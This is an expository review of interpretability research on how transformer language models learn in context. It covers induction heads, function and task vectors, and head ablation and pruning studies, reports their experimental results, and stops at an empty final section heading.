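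The score could stay constant while the mechanisms behind it change. The loss at position 50 keeps falling during training, and reducing an already low loss by another 0.4 nats is probably harder. Models may therefore need additional mechanisms later in training to keep the score constant. For this reason, Olsson and colleagues consider their argument stronger for models that have just gone through the phase change than for fully trained ones.

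### Changing the architecture

If induction heads cause the improvement, making them easier to form should make the improvement come sooner. Testing this by intervention gives stronger evidence than watching the heads and the improvement appear together. Olsson and colleagues did so with the variant described earlier, which they call "smeared keys". Each head learns how much to blend a position's key vector with the previous position's. If a head gives a position's own key a weight of 0.1 and the previous key 0.9, the key vector at a B that follows an A comes mostly from A, so a later A can match it directly.

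If induction heads are the main source of in-context learning, one-layer models with smeared keys should go through a phase change, and deeper models with smeared keys might go through theirs earlier than usual. If induction heads are only one of several important causes, part of the improvement in in-context learning might come early and the rest at the usual time. The results fitted the first hypothesis. The one-layer model with smeared keys went through a phase change, which the ordinary one-layer model did not, and the two-layer model with smeared keys went through its phase change earlier than the ordinary two-layer model.

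This also makes the shared-cause objection less plausible for the smallest models. A one-layer transformer cannot combine heads across layers, so learning to do so cannot explain why its predictions improved.

Olsson and colleagues ran the experiment only on models with one and two layers. They conclude that induction heads are the minimal mechanism for a large gain in in-context learning, but accept that bigger models may have other mechanisms, or may change mechanism as training continues. Smeared keys may help with more than induction, since they let a single head recognise a pair of neighbouring tokens wherever it occurs. *KV Shifting Attention Enhances Language Modeling* (2024) describes a successor to smeared keys, an architecture that blends neighbouring value vectors as well as key vectors to make induction easier to learn.

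In earlier work on how loss falls with model size, Kaplan and colleagues had found that one-layer transformers follow a different curve from deeper ones. Olsson and colleagues think it quite plausible that this is because one-layer models lack induction heads.

### Removing heads from small models

Olsson and colleagues regard their ablations as by far the strongest evidence. In small models without MLPs, almost all of the token-loss difference appeared to come from induction heads, from the start of the phase change to the end of training.

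The ablation experiment ran each model twice. The first run saved all attention weights. The second set one head's output to zero and forced every other head to use the saved weights. This removes what the head adds to the output, directly or through the value vectors of later heads, but preserves its influence on where later heads attend. That influence is the previous-token head's main role in the induction circuit, so the method measures the induction head's contribution but captures little of the previous-token head's.

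There is good reason to trust such a measurement in a model without MLPs. Ignoring the final normalisation, the logits are a sum of one term per head and one for the current token. The current token's term cannot depend on earlier text, so any gain from context must come through the heads. Each head's contribution is also nearly additive when the attention weights are fixed.

MLPs make the ablations harder to interpret. As with any zero ablation, removing a head may disrupt an MLP even if the head had no meaningful role. An MLP may also be able to get the information it needs from either of two heads, so removing one does little harm. Olsson and colleagues therefore consider the ablations conclusive for small models without MLPs, but only suggestive of how much the heads contribute overall to in-context learning in models with MLPs.

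In the same experiment, the researchers also compared how the loss on each of 10,000 tokens changed over the phase change with how it changed when they removed a head. Removing an induction head tended to change the loss in the opposite direction from the phase change, which means that it partly undid the phase change.

Olsson and colleagues found two results that did not fit the hypothesis and that they could not explain. In the six-layer model with MLPs, ablating one particular induction head had the opposite effect on the token-loss difference from ablating the others. In the six-layer model without MLPs, a head that was not an induction head developed late in training, and removing it also had an effect that resembled a reversal of the phase change.

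Removing most of the other heads increased the token-loss difference. The researchers suggest that this happens because a model can predict some tokens either from general knowledge of language or from the context. Damaging its general knowledge therefore raises the loss more early in a text, where there is little context to use, than later. The difference between the two positions grows even though the model has become worse. A change in this measure after an ablation can therefore reflect damage to ordinary prediction as well as a change in the use of context.

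No heads were ablated in the full-scale models. Larger models have more heads and need more computation per run, so the computation needed to ablate every head grows roughly as the number of parameters to the power of 1.33. A model with a thousand times as many parameters needs about ten thousand times as much computation. Later studies, including one by Yin and Steinhardt and *A circuit for predicting hierarchical structure in-context in Large Language Models* (2025), have removed induction heads from models with billions of parameters, but the original case for large models had to rely on other evidence.

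### Heads that do more than copy

Part of that evidence comes from examples in the 13-billion-parameter model. If induction heads could only repeat text, they could hardly account for most in-context learning, so Olsson and colleagues looked for heads that pass the test on repeated random tokens and also do something more abstract.

One head copies text. When the researchers repeated the opening sentences of the Harry Potter passage, it attended to the word that came next in the first copy and raised that word's logit. Another head, the one mentioned earlier that scores high on induction but low on copying, helps to translate. Given the same sentence in English, French and German, it attends to the word in an earlier version that should come next in meaning. A plot of its attention weights shows a wandering diagonal line, because the three languages order their words differently.

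A third head classifies. The researchers wrote lines that each contained two words and a number, according to this scheme:

| First word | Second word | Label |
|---|---|---|
| month | animal | 0 |
| month | fruit | 1 |
| colour | animal | 2 |
| colour | fruit | 3 |

A prompt might contain "June grape: 1", "blue pear: 3" and "April frog: 0", and then "September lion:". No earlier line contains "September" or "lion", so literal matching doesn't help. The model has to find a line with the same combination of categories and copy its label. From the colons, the head directed about 65% of its attention to correct positions. Spreading attention evenly over earlier labels would have put about a quarter on correct ones, assuming the four types are equally common. The head often gave little attention to lines that shared a word but had the wrong label. At "January bird", for example, it attended mainly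 to "April fish" and not to "grey bird".

The same head had an induction score of 0.94 and a copying score of 0.69, so it meets the strict definition of an induction head. Olsson and colleagues offer two possible reasons why one head can both copy and match by meaning. It may implement a general matching procedure that includes copying as a special case, much as copying an English sentence is a translation from English into English. Or it may copy when it works on raw tokens, and match by meaning when earlier layers have converted the tokens into more abstract representations.

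These examples are hand-picked, as Olsson and colleagues acknowledge. They show that some induction heads can take part in abstract tasks, but not how often this happens. They also don't show that the model needs these heads, since nobody removed them to see whether translation or classification got worse. A head that attends to a correct label 65% of the time may be doing the classification, or it may be using the result of a classification already done by earlier layers.

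### Why the mechanism ought to help

Another argument is based on how induction heads work. An induction head searches the context for an earlier case like the present one and predicts the same outcome, which makes it a nearest-neighbour method. Such methods improve with more data, and a longer context contains more cases to match. Induction heads should therefore lower the loss later in a text, and so contribute to in-context learning as Olsson and colleagues measure it.

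This is a strong argument that induction heads contribute something, but it doesn't indicate how much. The researchers made a stronger claim only for the two-layer model without MLPs, because they could find no serious alternative there. The only other candidate was a cruder kind of copying head, but one-layer models also have these heads and show no comparable gain from context.

For large models, the argument rests on what the circuit could do. As the worked example showed, the circuit can match similar vectors as well as identical ones, so it could find similar cases if the vectors represented meanings or grammatical roles. Olsson and colleagues expected the more abstract heads to work this way and to match on more than one preceding token, but they could not check this from the weights of models with MLPs.

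Olsson and colleagues also looked for earlier findings that might contradict their hypothesis. O'Connor and Andreas had found that word order in the context matters, as one would expect if models rely on what followed the same word earlier. But in some of their experiments with retrained models, the loss improved when the context contained only nouns, which seems inconsistent with the hypothesis. Olsson and colleagues gave this result less weight because the differences were small and retraining itself introduces variation.

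### From small models to large ones

The last argument extrapolates from small models to large ones. Models of both sizes go through a phase change, gain about the same amount of in-context learning, follow similar paths in the projection of their losses, and form induction heads. Olsson and colleagues would expect a different mechanism in large models to show up in at least one of their measurements, but they saw no sign of one.

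The paper's appendix reports some differences between small and large models. In the small models without MLPs, induction heads formed in the last layer. In the models with 24 and 40 layers, most formed in the first half of the network, which leaves many later layers to transform their output. Induction heads were also easier to distinguish from other heads in the small models. Both differences suggest that an induction head in a large model may be one step in a longer computation, though neither refutes the hypothesis. In a comment published with the paper, Tom Lieberum, then a student at the University of Amsterdam, reported likely induction heads in the public models GPT-2 and GPT-Neo, mostly from the middle layers onwards. This confirms that such heads are common, but not that they account for most in-context learning in those models.

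The measurements may also be too coarse to reveal a change of mechanism. The token-loss difference is one of the main pieces of evidence for continuity across model sizes, but it does not capture how few-shot ability grows with size. Olsson and colleagues themselves urge caution about extrapolating over several orders of magnitude, since some abilities, such as arithmetic, appear suddenly as models grow.

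### How strong is the case?

Olsson and colleagues graded each argument separately for small and large models. For the claim that induction heads supply the *majority* of in-context learning, their grades are as follows:

| Argument | Small, without MLPs | Small, with MLPs | Large |
|---|---|---|---|
| Heads and ability appear together | medium, correlational | medium, correlational | medium, correlational |
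| Smeared keys shift both | medium, interventional | medium, interventional | weak, interventional |
| Ablation | strong, causal | medium, causal | none |
| Abstract behaviour of heads | none | none | plausibility |
| Known mechanism | weak, mechanistic | none | none |
| Continuity with small models | none | none | analogy |
| **Strongest evidence overall** | **strong, causal** | **medium, causal** | **medium, correlational** |

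They rated the evidence for the weaker claim, that induction heads contribute *something*, as strong and causal in both kinds of small model. In large models they rated the evidence as medium; it came from correlations and the known mechanism.

Combining the arguments does little to strengthen the case for large models, because several share a weakness. The analogy with small models and the coincidence in time both depend on the token-loss difference, and the grade for the smeared-key evidence extends a result from models with one or two layers. Yin and Steinhardt later described the initial evidence as coming from models with one to three layers and no MLPs. That omits most of the 34 models, but it fairly describes where the causal evidence is strongest.

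Biderman, Khan and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, cite the discovery as a success for the study of models during training, and add that subsequent results have "deepened and complicated" the link. Olsson and colleagues anticipated the main complication. The alternative they found most compelling was that many kinds of "composition heads", which use the output of earlier heads, form alongside induction heads during the phase change. This is a more specific form of the shared-cause objection. Large models have more heads, so they have room for combinations that small models don't. Above a certain size, these other heads might together contribute more to in-context learning than induction heads do, even if induction heads account for nearly all of it in a two-layer model.

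The two hypotheses predict the same timing but different ablation results. If induction heads are the main source, removing them from a large model should eliminate most of its in-context learning, and removing other composition heads should have much less effect. If the alternative is right, the model should keep much of this ability without induction heads.

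## How do function vector heads carry a task from examples to answer?

In 2023 Todd and colleagues searched for heads with a causal effect on few-shot answers, without assuming that those heads would copy anything. They found a small group whose combined output specifies the task for the rest of the model, and named this output a function vector. Hendel, Geva and Globerson (2023), in *In-Context Learning Creates Task Vectors*, posted a similar finding on the same day, as Todd and colleagues note on their project page. In their account, a model compresses the set of demonstrations $S$ into a single vector $\theta(S)$ and then answers the query $x$ from that vector and the query alone:

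$$\text{answer} = f(x;\, \theta(S))$$

A task vector in this sense comes from the residual stream at the end of the prompt, where the outputs of all earlier heads and MLPs are summed. A function vector is the sum of a few selected heads' outputs, so only explanations based on function vectors attribute the task to particular heads.

Todd and colleagues began with the residual stream too. They averaged it at layer 12 of GPT-J over many antonym prompts and added the average to prompts without demonstrations. The model then gave the right antonym 24.3% of the time. To get a stronger effect, they looked for the heads that had supplied the useful part of that average.

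### Finding the heads

Take the prompt "hot: cold, big: small, early: late, fast:", where the right answer is "slow". The procedure first runs the model on many intact antonym prompts like this one, keeping only those it answers correctly. For head $j$ in layer $\ell$, it averages the head's output at the last token over the set of prompts $P_t$ for task $t$:

$$\bar a^{\,t}_{\ell j} = \frac{1}{|P_t|} \sum_{p \in P_t} a_{\ell j}(p)$$

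Because the prompts have different demonstrations and queries, averaging mostly removes what was specific to "fast" and keeps what the head writes on antonym prompts in general.

Next, the experimenter shuffles the answers: "hot: late, big: cold, early: small, fast:". The layout is intact and the words are plausible, but the pairs no longer show opposites. While the model processes this prompt, the experimenter replaces one head's output at the last token with its antonym average and records how much the probability of "slow" rises. This rise is the head's causal indirect effect:

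$$\text{CIE}(a_{\ell j} \mid \tilde p) = f(\tilde p \mid a_{\ell j} := \bar a^{\,t}_{\ell j})[y] - f(\tilde p)[y]$$

Here $\tilde p$ is the shuffled prompt and $f(\tilde p)[y]$ is the probability that the model gives to the right answer $y$. If "slow" had a probability of 5% before the replacement and 11% after it, the effect would be 0.06. Averaging over the shuffled prompts $\tilde P_t$ of each task, and then over all tasks $\mathcal{T}$, gives the average indirect effect:

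$$\text{AIE}(a_{\ell j}) = \underset{t \in \mathcal{T}}{\operatorname{mean}}\;\, \underset{\tilde p \in \tilde P_t}{\operatorname{mean}}\;\, \text{CIE}(a_{\ell j} \mid \tilde p)$$

Todd and colleagues kept the ten highest-scoring heads in GPT-J and 100 in Llama 2 70B, about 2% of the heads in each model. GPT-J's ten sit mostly in the early-middle layers. At the last token they attend mainly to the answers in the demonstrations, such as "cold" and "small". The function vector for a task is the sum of the average outputs of this set, $\mathcal{A}$:

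$$v_t = \sum_{(\ell, j) \in \mathcal{A}} \bar a^{\,t}_{\ell j}$$

Because the score pools all tasks, the same ten heads supply every function vector in GPT-J. The vectors for antonyms and capitals differ only because these heads produce different outputs on the two tasks' prompts.

The score comes from denoising, so it doesn't show that the model needs these heads. Testing that requires ablation. Wang (2026), in *Function-Vector Heads Are Two Populations*, also found that some candidate heads suppress the right answer instead of promoting it.

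### What happens when the vector is added

Todd and colleagues added each function vector to the residual stream at the last token, about a third of the way through the model. They did this for prompts with shuffled answers and for prompts with only a query. Average accuracy over six tasks was as follows:

| Model | Shuffled answers | Shuffled, with vector | No demonstrations | None, with vector |
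|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-J (6 billion parameters) | 39.1% | 90.8% | 5.5% | 57.5% |
| GPT-NeoX (20 billion) | 32.5% | 90.7% | 6.7% | 57.1% |
| Llama 2 (70 billion) | 52.3% | 96.5% | 8.2% | 83.8% |

These figures count only queries that the model answered correctly when given ten proper demonstrations. For GPT-J, one vector could therefore replace the ten demonstrations in 57.5% of the cases where they worked. On 34 other tasks, the share was 46.1% for GPT-J and 74.2% for Llama 2.

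The vector also works in ordinary sentences. After "When I think of the word 'x', it usually means", GPT-J continued with an antonym 0.3% of the time without the antonym vector and 67.7% of the time with it. With the capitals vector, it completed "When you think of Netherlands," as "you think of Amsterdam".

Selecting heads made a large difference in GPT-J. Without demonstrations, the function vector reached 57.5% accuracy over the six tasks, while the average of the whole residual stream reached 9.5%. But this advantage may not be general. *Task Vectors, Learned Not Extracted* (Yang, Cho and colleagues, 2025) compared the two kinds of vector in Llama 3.1 8B on seven datasets, adding each at the middle layer. Residual-stream vectors gave 37.8% accuracy and function vectors 37.3%.

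### Does the vector contain the answer?

Todd and colleagues hold that a function vector doesn't perform the task but triggers a procedure that does. The way they use it already points in this direction. They add the same antonym vector after "fast" and after "hot", so it can't hold "slow" for one and "cold" for the other. It can't be a fixed step between word vectors either, because antonyms run both ways. A step $v$ that led from "hot" to "cold" and back again would have to satisfy

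$$\text{cold} = \text{hot} + v, \qquad \text{hot} = \text{cold} + v,$$

which is possible only if $v = 0$. Some later component has to combine the vector with the query.

Todd and colleagues found that accuracy fell sharply when they added function vectors in late layers, where few heads and MLPs remain to act on them. This supports the view that later layers use the vector to compute the answer. If the vector simply raised the logits of the right answers, it should work as well late as early, because anything added to the residual stream stays in the sum until the last layer.

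They also converted the vectors into token scores with the unembedding matrix. The top tokens for the capitals vector were "Moscow", "Bangkok", "Paris", "London" and "Madrid". Those for the antonym vector were words that suggest reversal, such as "lesser", "wrong" and "negate". To test whether these top tokens fully explain the vectors' effect, the researchers built artificial vectors that gave nearly the same scores to the top 100 tokens. Without demonstrations, the artificial capitals vector reached 58.1% accuracy, with wide variation between runs, compared with 83.2% for the real one. The artificial antonym vector reached 4.8%, compared with 48.2% for the real one.

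The two tasks may therefore work differently. The word "Egypt" presumably already makes several Egyptian things more likely, so a general boost to capital cities would be enough to pick out Cairo. A similar boost could not produce antonyms, because almost any adjective is the opposite of some other adjective. The case for a triggered procedure is therefore much stronger for antonyms than for capitals.

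Function vectors can also specify parts of a procedure separately. Todd and colleagues gave GPT-J lists of countries and extracted vectors for three tasks: copying the first item, copying the last item, and naming the capital of the first. They then combined them:

$$v^*_{\text{last, capital}} = v_{\text{last, copy}} + v_{\text{first, capital}} - v_{\text{first, copy}}$$

The combined vector made GPT-J name the capital of the last country in a list 60% of the time. GPT-J did so 32% of the time when given ten demonstrations of the task, and 15% of the time with a vector extracted from those demonstrations. This suggests that choosing an item and transforming it are partly separate operations. But the method doesn't always work. For translating the last word of a list into French, accuracy was 6% with the combined vector and 45% with demonstrations.

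Yang and colleagues tested the trigger account in another way. Without using demonstrations, they trained a vector by gradient descent to raise the probability of the right answer, keeping the model's weights fixed. At the middle layer of Llama 3.1 8B, trained vectors reached 83.5%, slightly more than the model reached with eight demonstrations. They also kept some of their effect in late layers, where extracted vectors fail, so the late drop that Todd and colleagues saw does not prove that late layers cannot use a task representation. Vectors trained at late layers decode to task-related words, which suggests that they raise the logits of suitable answers more directly.

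Vectors injected at early layers depend more on later heads for their effect. When such a head attends to the last token, its OV circuit adds a transformed copy $W_O W_V \theta$ of the vector $\theta$ to the residual stream, scaled by the attention weight. Yang and colleagues summed these transformed vectors over all later heads and recovered much of the gain in accuracy by injecting the sum. Ablating the 10% of later heads with the most influence on the answer hurt performance far more than ablating a random 10%.

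More surprisingly, on a task of labelling film reviews as positive or negative, a single matrix described quite well how the later layers transform the vector. A matrix applied to a fixed vector gives the same shift for every review. That shift can raise the logits of both labels, but the choice between them must come from how the model processes the review. A constant shift may be enough for a task with two labels, but it doesn't explain how a model produces "slow" when given "fast". Also, a trained vector shows what a model can respond to, which may differ from what its heads write when it processes demonstrations.

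### Does one task have one vector?

If the heads carried only a description of the task, the prompt's layout shouldn't matter, and modest changes to it do little harm. When Todd and colleagues varied the labels and separators in 20 ways, function vectors still raised GPT-J's average accuracy on prompts without demonstrations from 6.2% to 40.0%.

Opiełka, Rosenbusch and Stevenson (2026), in *Causality ≠ Invariance*, made larger changes, presenting seven concepts, including antonyms, synonyms and cause and effect, as open questions in English, open questions in French or Spanish, and multiple-choice questions. In four models with 7 to 72 billion parameters, a concept's function vectors from open and multiple-choice questions were nearly orthogonal (they pointed in unrelated directions). In Llama 3.1 70B, vectors for different concepts had an average cosine similarity of 0.90 (1 means the same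 direction) when they came from the same type of question. These vectors evidently contain mostly information about the format.

The researchers then looked for heads that represent the concept regardless of format. For each head, they computed how similar its outputs were for every pair of 1,050 prompts, and ranked the heads by how well this similarity tracked whether the two prompts shared a concept. They call the summed output of the top heads a concept vector. Few of these top heads were also among those with the largest causal effects. In every model, the top five heads in the two rankings had no overlap, and the top 20 shared zero to four heads.

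To compare what the vectors do, they mixed three antonym pairs with two English-to-French translations in one prompt and ended it with "salty". Llama 3.1 70B started to answer in French, giving "sweet" a probability of only 2%. They then added antonym vectors taken from different formats:

| Source of the antonym vector | Function vector mainly raises | Concept vector mainly raises |
|---|---|---|
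| Open questions in English | "sweet" (+56 points) | "sweet" (+49) |
| Open questions in French | the beginnings of French antonyms (+31 and +27) | "sweet" (+54) |
| Multiple choice | an opening bracket (+53) | "sweet" (+35) |

The function vector from French prompts makes the model give the opposite of "salty" in French, and the one from multiple-choice prompts makes it start a multiple-choice answer. Concept vectors transfer better between formats, but they had hardly any effect on prompts without demonstrations. Patching picked out the usual function vector heads rather than the concept vector heads, even when Opiełka and colleagues inserted outputs from one format into another. The heads that drive few-shot answers therefore output something closer to "antonym, as a multiple-choice answer" than to "antonym", and the most abstract representation of the task in these models doesn't drive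 those answers.

A written instruction can specify the same task as a set of demonstrations. Davidson, Gureckis and colleagues (2025), in *Do different prompting methods yield a common task representation in language models?*, adapted function vector extraction to instructions such as "Map a country to its capital city". An instruction has no answers to shuffle, so they replaced the instruction with uninformative text of similar length and probability, taken from sequences sampled from the model, Wikipedia passages, or instructions for other tasks. In the best models, the resulting vectors raised accuracy without demonstrations from below 20% to above 50%.

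In Llama 3.2 3B, seven of the top 20 heads for instructions were also among the top 20 for demonstrations; in Llama 3.1 8B, four were. This overlap is small but not accidental, since two random sets of 20 from the larger model's 1,024 heads would share fewer than one head on average.

Adding the demonstration and instruction vectors together usually worked better than adding either alone, as expected if they carry different information. But in some models, adding the same vector twice helped about as much, so part of the benefit comes from a stronger intervention. Davidson and colleagues also combined heads found with one kind of prompt with outputs recorded from the other. Instruction heads with demonstration outputs mostly worked better than demonstration heads with instruction outputs, so the two routes overlap, but unequally. Demonstration vectors also worked in models without instruction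 training, whereas instruction vectors were much more effective after it.

### What a single vector cannot represent

Dong, Jiang and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding Task Vectors in In-Context Learning*, propose that a task vector acts as one extra demonstration, blended from those in the prompt. They derive a limit from this in a simplified transformer, whose attention has no softmax, on tasks where the answer is a matrix times the input, $y = Wx$. From $n$ demonstrations, one layer of such a model can estimate the matrix, up to scale, as

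$$W' \propto \sum_{i=1}^{n} y_i x_i^\top$$

Each term in the sum is a matrix of rank one, which turns every input into a multiple of a single vector, $y_i$. Several demonstrations together can produce a matrix of higher rank. A task vector instead blends the demonstrations, with weights $\beta_i$, into one pair:

$$x_{\text{tv}} = \sum_i \beta_i x_i, \qquad y_{\text{tv}} = \sum_i \beta_i y_i, \qquad W' \propto y_{\text{tv}}\, x_{\text{tv}}^\top$$

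This has rank one however many demonstrations went into the blend.

A rank-one matrix $W$ fails on tasks that run in both directions, such as changing lower-case letters to upper case and upper-case to lower. It would need to satisfy both $y = Wx$ and $x = Wy$. Since every output of $W$ is a multiple of the same vector, $y$ must equal $cx$ for some number $c$. Then $x = Wy = cWx = cy = c^2x$, so $c$ is 1 or −1. The matrix can therefore copy an input or reverse its sign, but it can't swap two unrelated vectors.

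Dong and colleagues checked the prediction in a seven-billion-parameter Llama model with ten demonstrations:

| Task | Demonstrations | Task vector |
|---|---|---|
| Lower to upper case | 100% | 91% |
| Upper to lower case | 100% | 99% |
| Both directions mixed | 100% | 55% |
| English and French, both directions mixed | 54% | 35% |
| Copying a letter | 100% | 98% |
| Antonyms | 83% | 73% |

On the mixed letter task, the vector made the model produce the right letter, but in an almost random case. This result is the most convincing because the model still did the task perfectly when given demonstrations. On mixed translation, the model did poorly even with demonstrations, so the vector's failure there is weaker evidence. Copying and antonyms are exceptions consistent with the theory, assuming that opposite words have roughly opposite vectors.

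A task vector can outperform the single demonstration it is said to equal. In a 13-billion-parameter Llama, a task vector alone gave 85% accuracy on a group of grammatical tasks, while one real demonstration gave 56%. A blend of many examples is evidently more useful than any one of them. If task vectors are limited because the model gets only one blend, using several should help. Dong and colleagues therefore put separate task vectors at every arrow that links an input to its answer, instead of only at the last. With four demonstrations in the prompt, accuracy on two-way tasks rose modestly, from 70.4% to 72.5%.

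These experiments used vectors from the residual stream, and the proof covers a much simpler network than Llama. Still, in the letter task, a model learned something from its demonstrations that one vector at the last token did not convey. Ordinary few-shot learning must therefore also use information at other positions or in other layers.

### Finding the heads without patching

Searching for function vector heads takes a lot of compute because the model must run again for each head and each shuffled prompt. Davidson and colleagues used 25 shuffled prompts per task, following Todd and colleagues. With that many prompts, GPT-J, which has 448 heads, needs 448 × 25 = 11,200 patched runs for one task.

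Adler, Byers and Crovella (2026), in *Attention Mean Fields Predict Average Representation Dynamics and Reveal Context-Specific Computation*, replace this search with a comparison against ordinary text. They run the model once over a large body of text and record, for each head, how much attention one kind of token pays to another on average. From this they predict what the head typically writes at a token of type $s$, such as a colon:

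$$\hat z_s = \sum_t P_{st}\, v(c_t)$$

Here $P_{st}$ is the average attention from type $s$ to type $t$, $c_t$ is the average residual-stream vector of type $t$, and $v$ is the head's transformation of what it attends to. The researchers then average the head's actual output $z$ at the final colon of a task's few-shot prompts and subtract the prediction:

$$r = \mathbb{E}_{\text{task prompts}}[z] - \hat z_{\,:}$$

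A long vector $r$ means the head does something on these prompts that it doesn't usually do at a colon. The method selects the heads with the longest vectors and adds those vectors up. It needs no shuffled prompts and runs each task prompt only once.

In GPT-J, this method chose between four and seven of the ten heads that Todd and colleagues had found, and vectors from both methods performed equally well. In Gemma 2 2B, the two selections shared only two or three heads out of ten, and the results varied greatly by task. The table gives accuracy without demonstrations, for vectors that sum either the heads' raw average outputs or their deviations $r$:

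| Task | Patching heads, raw | Patching heads, deviation | Mean-field heads, raw | Mean-field heads, deviation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Antonym | 57% | 82% | 79% | 76% |
| Capital | 91% | 91% | 1% | 1% |
| Past tense | 47% | 87% | 96% | 93% |
| Language of a country | 27% | 40% | 40% | 37% |
| Currency of a country | 7% | 38% | 0% | 0% |
| Translation into French | 0% | 10% | 38% | 26% |

The mean-field heads failed completely on capitals and currencies but did better than the patching heads on translation. Measuring unusual activity therefore takes little compute and helps suggest which heads matter, but it can't replace a causal test. The table also shows a flaw in the original way of building the vector. For heads found by patching, subtracting the typical output never lowered accuracy and improved it on five of the six tasks. The raw average apparently includes output that these heads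 produce at any colon, which interferes with the task.

Adler and colleagues also tried the method on GPT-2 Small, a far smaller model than any in the original study. With the capitals vector, GPT-2 output a capital city for all 120 test queries, but almost never the right one. When they decoded the vector from GPT-2's best capitals head, cities from the demonstrations had a median rank of 9 in the vocabulary, capitals that appeared in neither the demonstrations nor the test had a median rank of 34, and unrelated words ranked around 21,000. The vector thus specified the kind of answer, but GPT-2 lacked the later computation, or perhaps the knowledge, to find the particular city.

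## Which heads does few-shot learning depend on in trained models?

Function vector heads can trigger a task, but that doesn't show whether models depend on them, or on induction heads, when given ordinary demonstrations. Researchers have tested this by removing heads from trained models and measuring how many few-shot answers the models still get right.

### Pruning a model with 66 billion parameters

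In *Rethinking the Role of Scale for In-Context Learning*, Bansal, Gopalakrishnan and colleagues (2022) tested OPT-66B, Meta's open replica of GPT-3, on 14 tasks, mostly question answering and common-sense reasoning, with zero, one and five demonstrations. The model has 64 layers of 72 heads, 4,608 in all.

Removing each head in turn would have taken thousands of test runs per task, so they estimated importance from gradients. Write $a_h$ for the output of head $h$ and $L$ for the model's loss on the correct answer. The head's importance is

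$$I_h = \mathbb{E}\left|\,a_h^\top \frac{\partial L}{\partial a_h}\right|$$

The derivative measures how the loss responds to small changes in the head's output. Multiplying it by the output estimates how much the loss would change if that output shrank to zero. A single forward and backward pass over the data gives this estimate for every head.

The researchers then removed heads without restoring them, starting with the least important and retesting after every 10%. Average accuracy changed little until about 70% of the heads were gone. Removing MLPs lowered accuracy much sooner, with a sharp drop after about 20% were removed when the prompt had no demonstrations and about 10% when it had some. Few-shot accuracy in OPT-66B thus depends on a minority of heads, though that minority is about 30% of the total, or nearly 1,400 heads.

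To find out whether these were induction heads, Bansal and colleagues added up the induction scores of all heads and tracked how much of the total remained as they pruned. Most of it remained after they had removed the least important 20% of heads, and it declined steeply only after they had removed more than 40%. Unimportant heads therefore tend to have low induction scores. The total copying score fell steadily from the start, because many unimportant heads can copy too.

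This is evidence only of overlap, since the researchers never removed the induction heads while keeping the rest. It is also unclear whether the important heads have much to do with demonstrations. The ranking of heads for five-shot prompts correlated at 0.41 with the one-shot ranking and 0.37 with the zero-shot ranking. If demonstrations made the model rely on a special set of heads, one would expect a much bigger gap between those two figures. The formula also takes the absolute value of the effect, so a head that works against the right answer can score as high as one that supports it.

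### Removing induction heads and blocking their attention

In *Induction Heads as an Essential Mechanism for Pattern Matching in In-context Learning*, Crosbie and Shutova (2024) ablated induction heads in Llama-3-8B and InternLM2-20B. They ranked each model's heads by induction score and ablated the top 1% and the top 3%, which is about 10 and 31 of Llama's 1,024 heads and about 23 and 69 of InternLM2's 2,304. They replaced each ablated head's output with its average over ordinary English text. As a control, they ablated the same number of random heads from the same layers, so that a difference in damage could not come from the layers alone.

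In their main tasks, the model labels sequences with the arbitrary words "Foo" and "Bar". In one, four letters that alternate, such as "X H X H", are "Foo" and four random letters are "Bar". In another, a fruit followed by an animal gets one label, and a piece of furniture followed by a profession gets the other. Such pairings are rare in ordinary text, so the model has to learn them from the prompt, and without demonstrations it scored close to chance. In the two-label word task, the researchers also left out any demonstration that shared a word with the query. For example, a prompt with the query "mango shark" never included "mango monkey: Foo", so the model could not find the label by matching "mango".

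The table gives accuracy in percent, with 10 demonstrations for the two-label tasks and 20 for the four-label task. The "blocked" columns come from a second experiment, described below.

| Task | Intact | Top 1% removed | Top 1% blocked | Random 1% removed | Top 3% removed | Top 3% blocked | Random 3% removed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama: alternating letters | 91.3 | 59.7 | 65.3 | 85.9 | 51.5 | 58.7 | 79.7 |
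| Llama: word pairs, two labels | 99.4 | 96.2 | 97.3 | 99.3 | 69.4 | 82.2 | 98.3 |
| Llama: word pairs, four labels | 78.3 | 55.2 | 59.8 | 76.5 | 40.8 | 45.2 | 71.4 |
| InternLM2: alternating letters | 88.1 | 73.4 | 72.1 | 86.9 | 72.5 | 61.2 | 84.1 |
| InternLM2: word pairs, two labels | 95.6 | 90.0 | 88.2 | 94.6 | 89.1 | 83.3 | 96.3 |
| InternLM2: word pairs, four labels | 77.3 | 67.9 | 65.4 | 76.8 | 41.3 | 37.4 | 73.1 |

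With two labels, guessing gives 50% accuracy. Removing 31 induction heads therefore eliminated almost everything Llama had learned from the prompt about alternating letters, while removing 31 other heads from the same layers lowered its accuracy by less than 12 points.

Crosbie and Shutova measured how much demonstrations helped on ordinary language tasks by subtracting accuracy with no demonstrations from accuracy with ten. In Llama, removing the top 1% of induction heads cut this benefit by 63.8% when the task was to tell subjective sentences from objective ones, compared with 11.8% for removing random heads. For classifying the sentiment of film reviews, the benefit fell by 113%, so the model did slightly worse with demonstrations than without them. For hate-speech detection, however, removing induction heads had no more effect than removing random ones.

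The second experiment kept the heads but blocked only their induction pattern. Before the softmax, the researchers set a head's attention score to minus infinity for every token that had followed an earlier token of the same kind as the current one. At a fruit, the head could no longer attend to words that had followed earlier fruits, and at a colon it could no longer attend to the labels that had followed earlier colons. In Llama this usually did somewhat less damage than ablating the heads, but in InternLM2 it did more. A possible reason is that attention weights must still sum to one, so a blocked head attends to something else and may output misleading information, whereas an ablated head outputs a harmless average.

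This shows that the heads' attention to particular earlier tokens matters, but not that they copy those tokens. Function vector heads also attend from the end of the prompt to the answers in the demonstrations, so blocking the path from the last colon to the earlier labels would disable them too. The right answer in these tasks is also always one of the labels in the prompt, so a head that finds the right demonstration and copies its label solves the task. Crosbie and Shutova note that this kind of ablation cannot rule out further mechanisms.

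Other studies that removed induction heads had mixed results. Sabry and Belz (2025), in *Induction Signatures Are Not Enough*, trained models with 0.13 to 1 billion parameters and found that removing the top 2% of induction heads in each layer harmed few-shot performance more than removing random heads. Their layers have only 12 to 24 heads, so 2% presumably meant one head per layer, or about 4% to 8% of the heads. *Understanding and Controlling Repetition Neurons and Induction Heads in In-Context Learning* (2025) reports that removing three top induction heads from Llama-3.1-8B improved its ten-shot results on letter tasks like those Crosbie and Shutova used. Three heads are far fewer than the 10 or 31 in Crosbie and Shutova's experiments, and the model is a later version, so the two results can both be right. But the improvement suggests that no single top-ranked head is indispensable.

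### Separating induction heads from function vector heads

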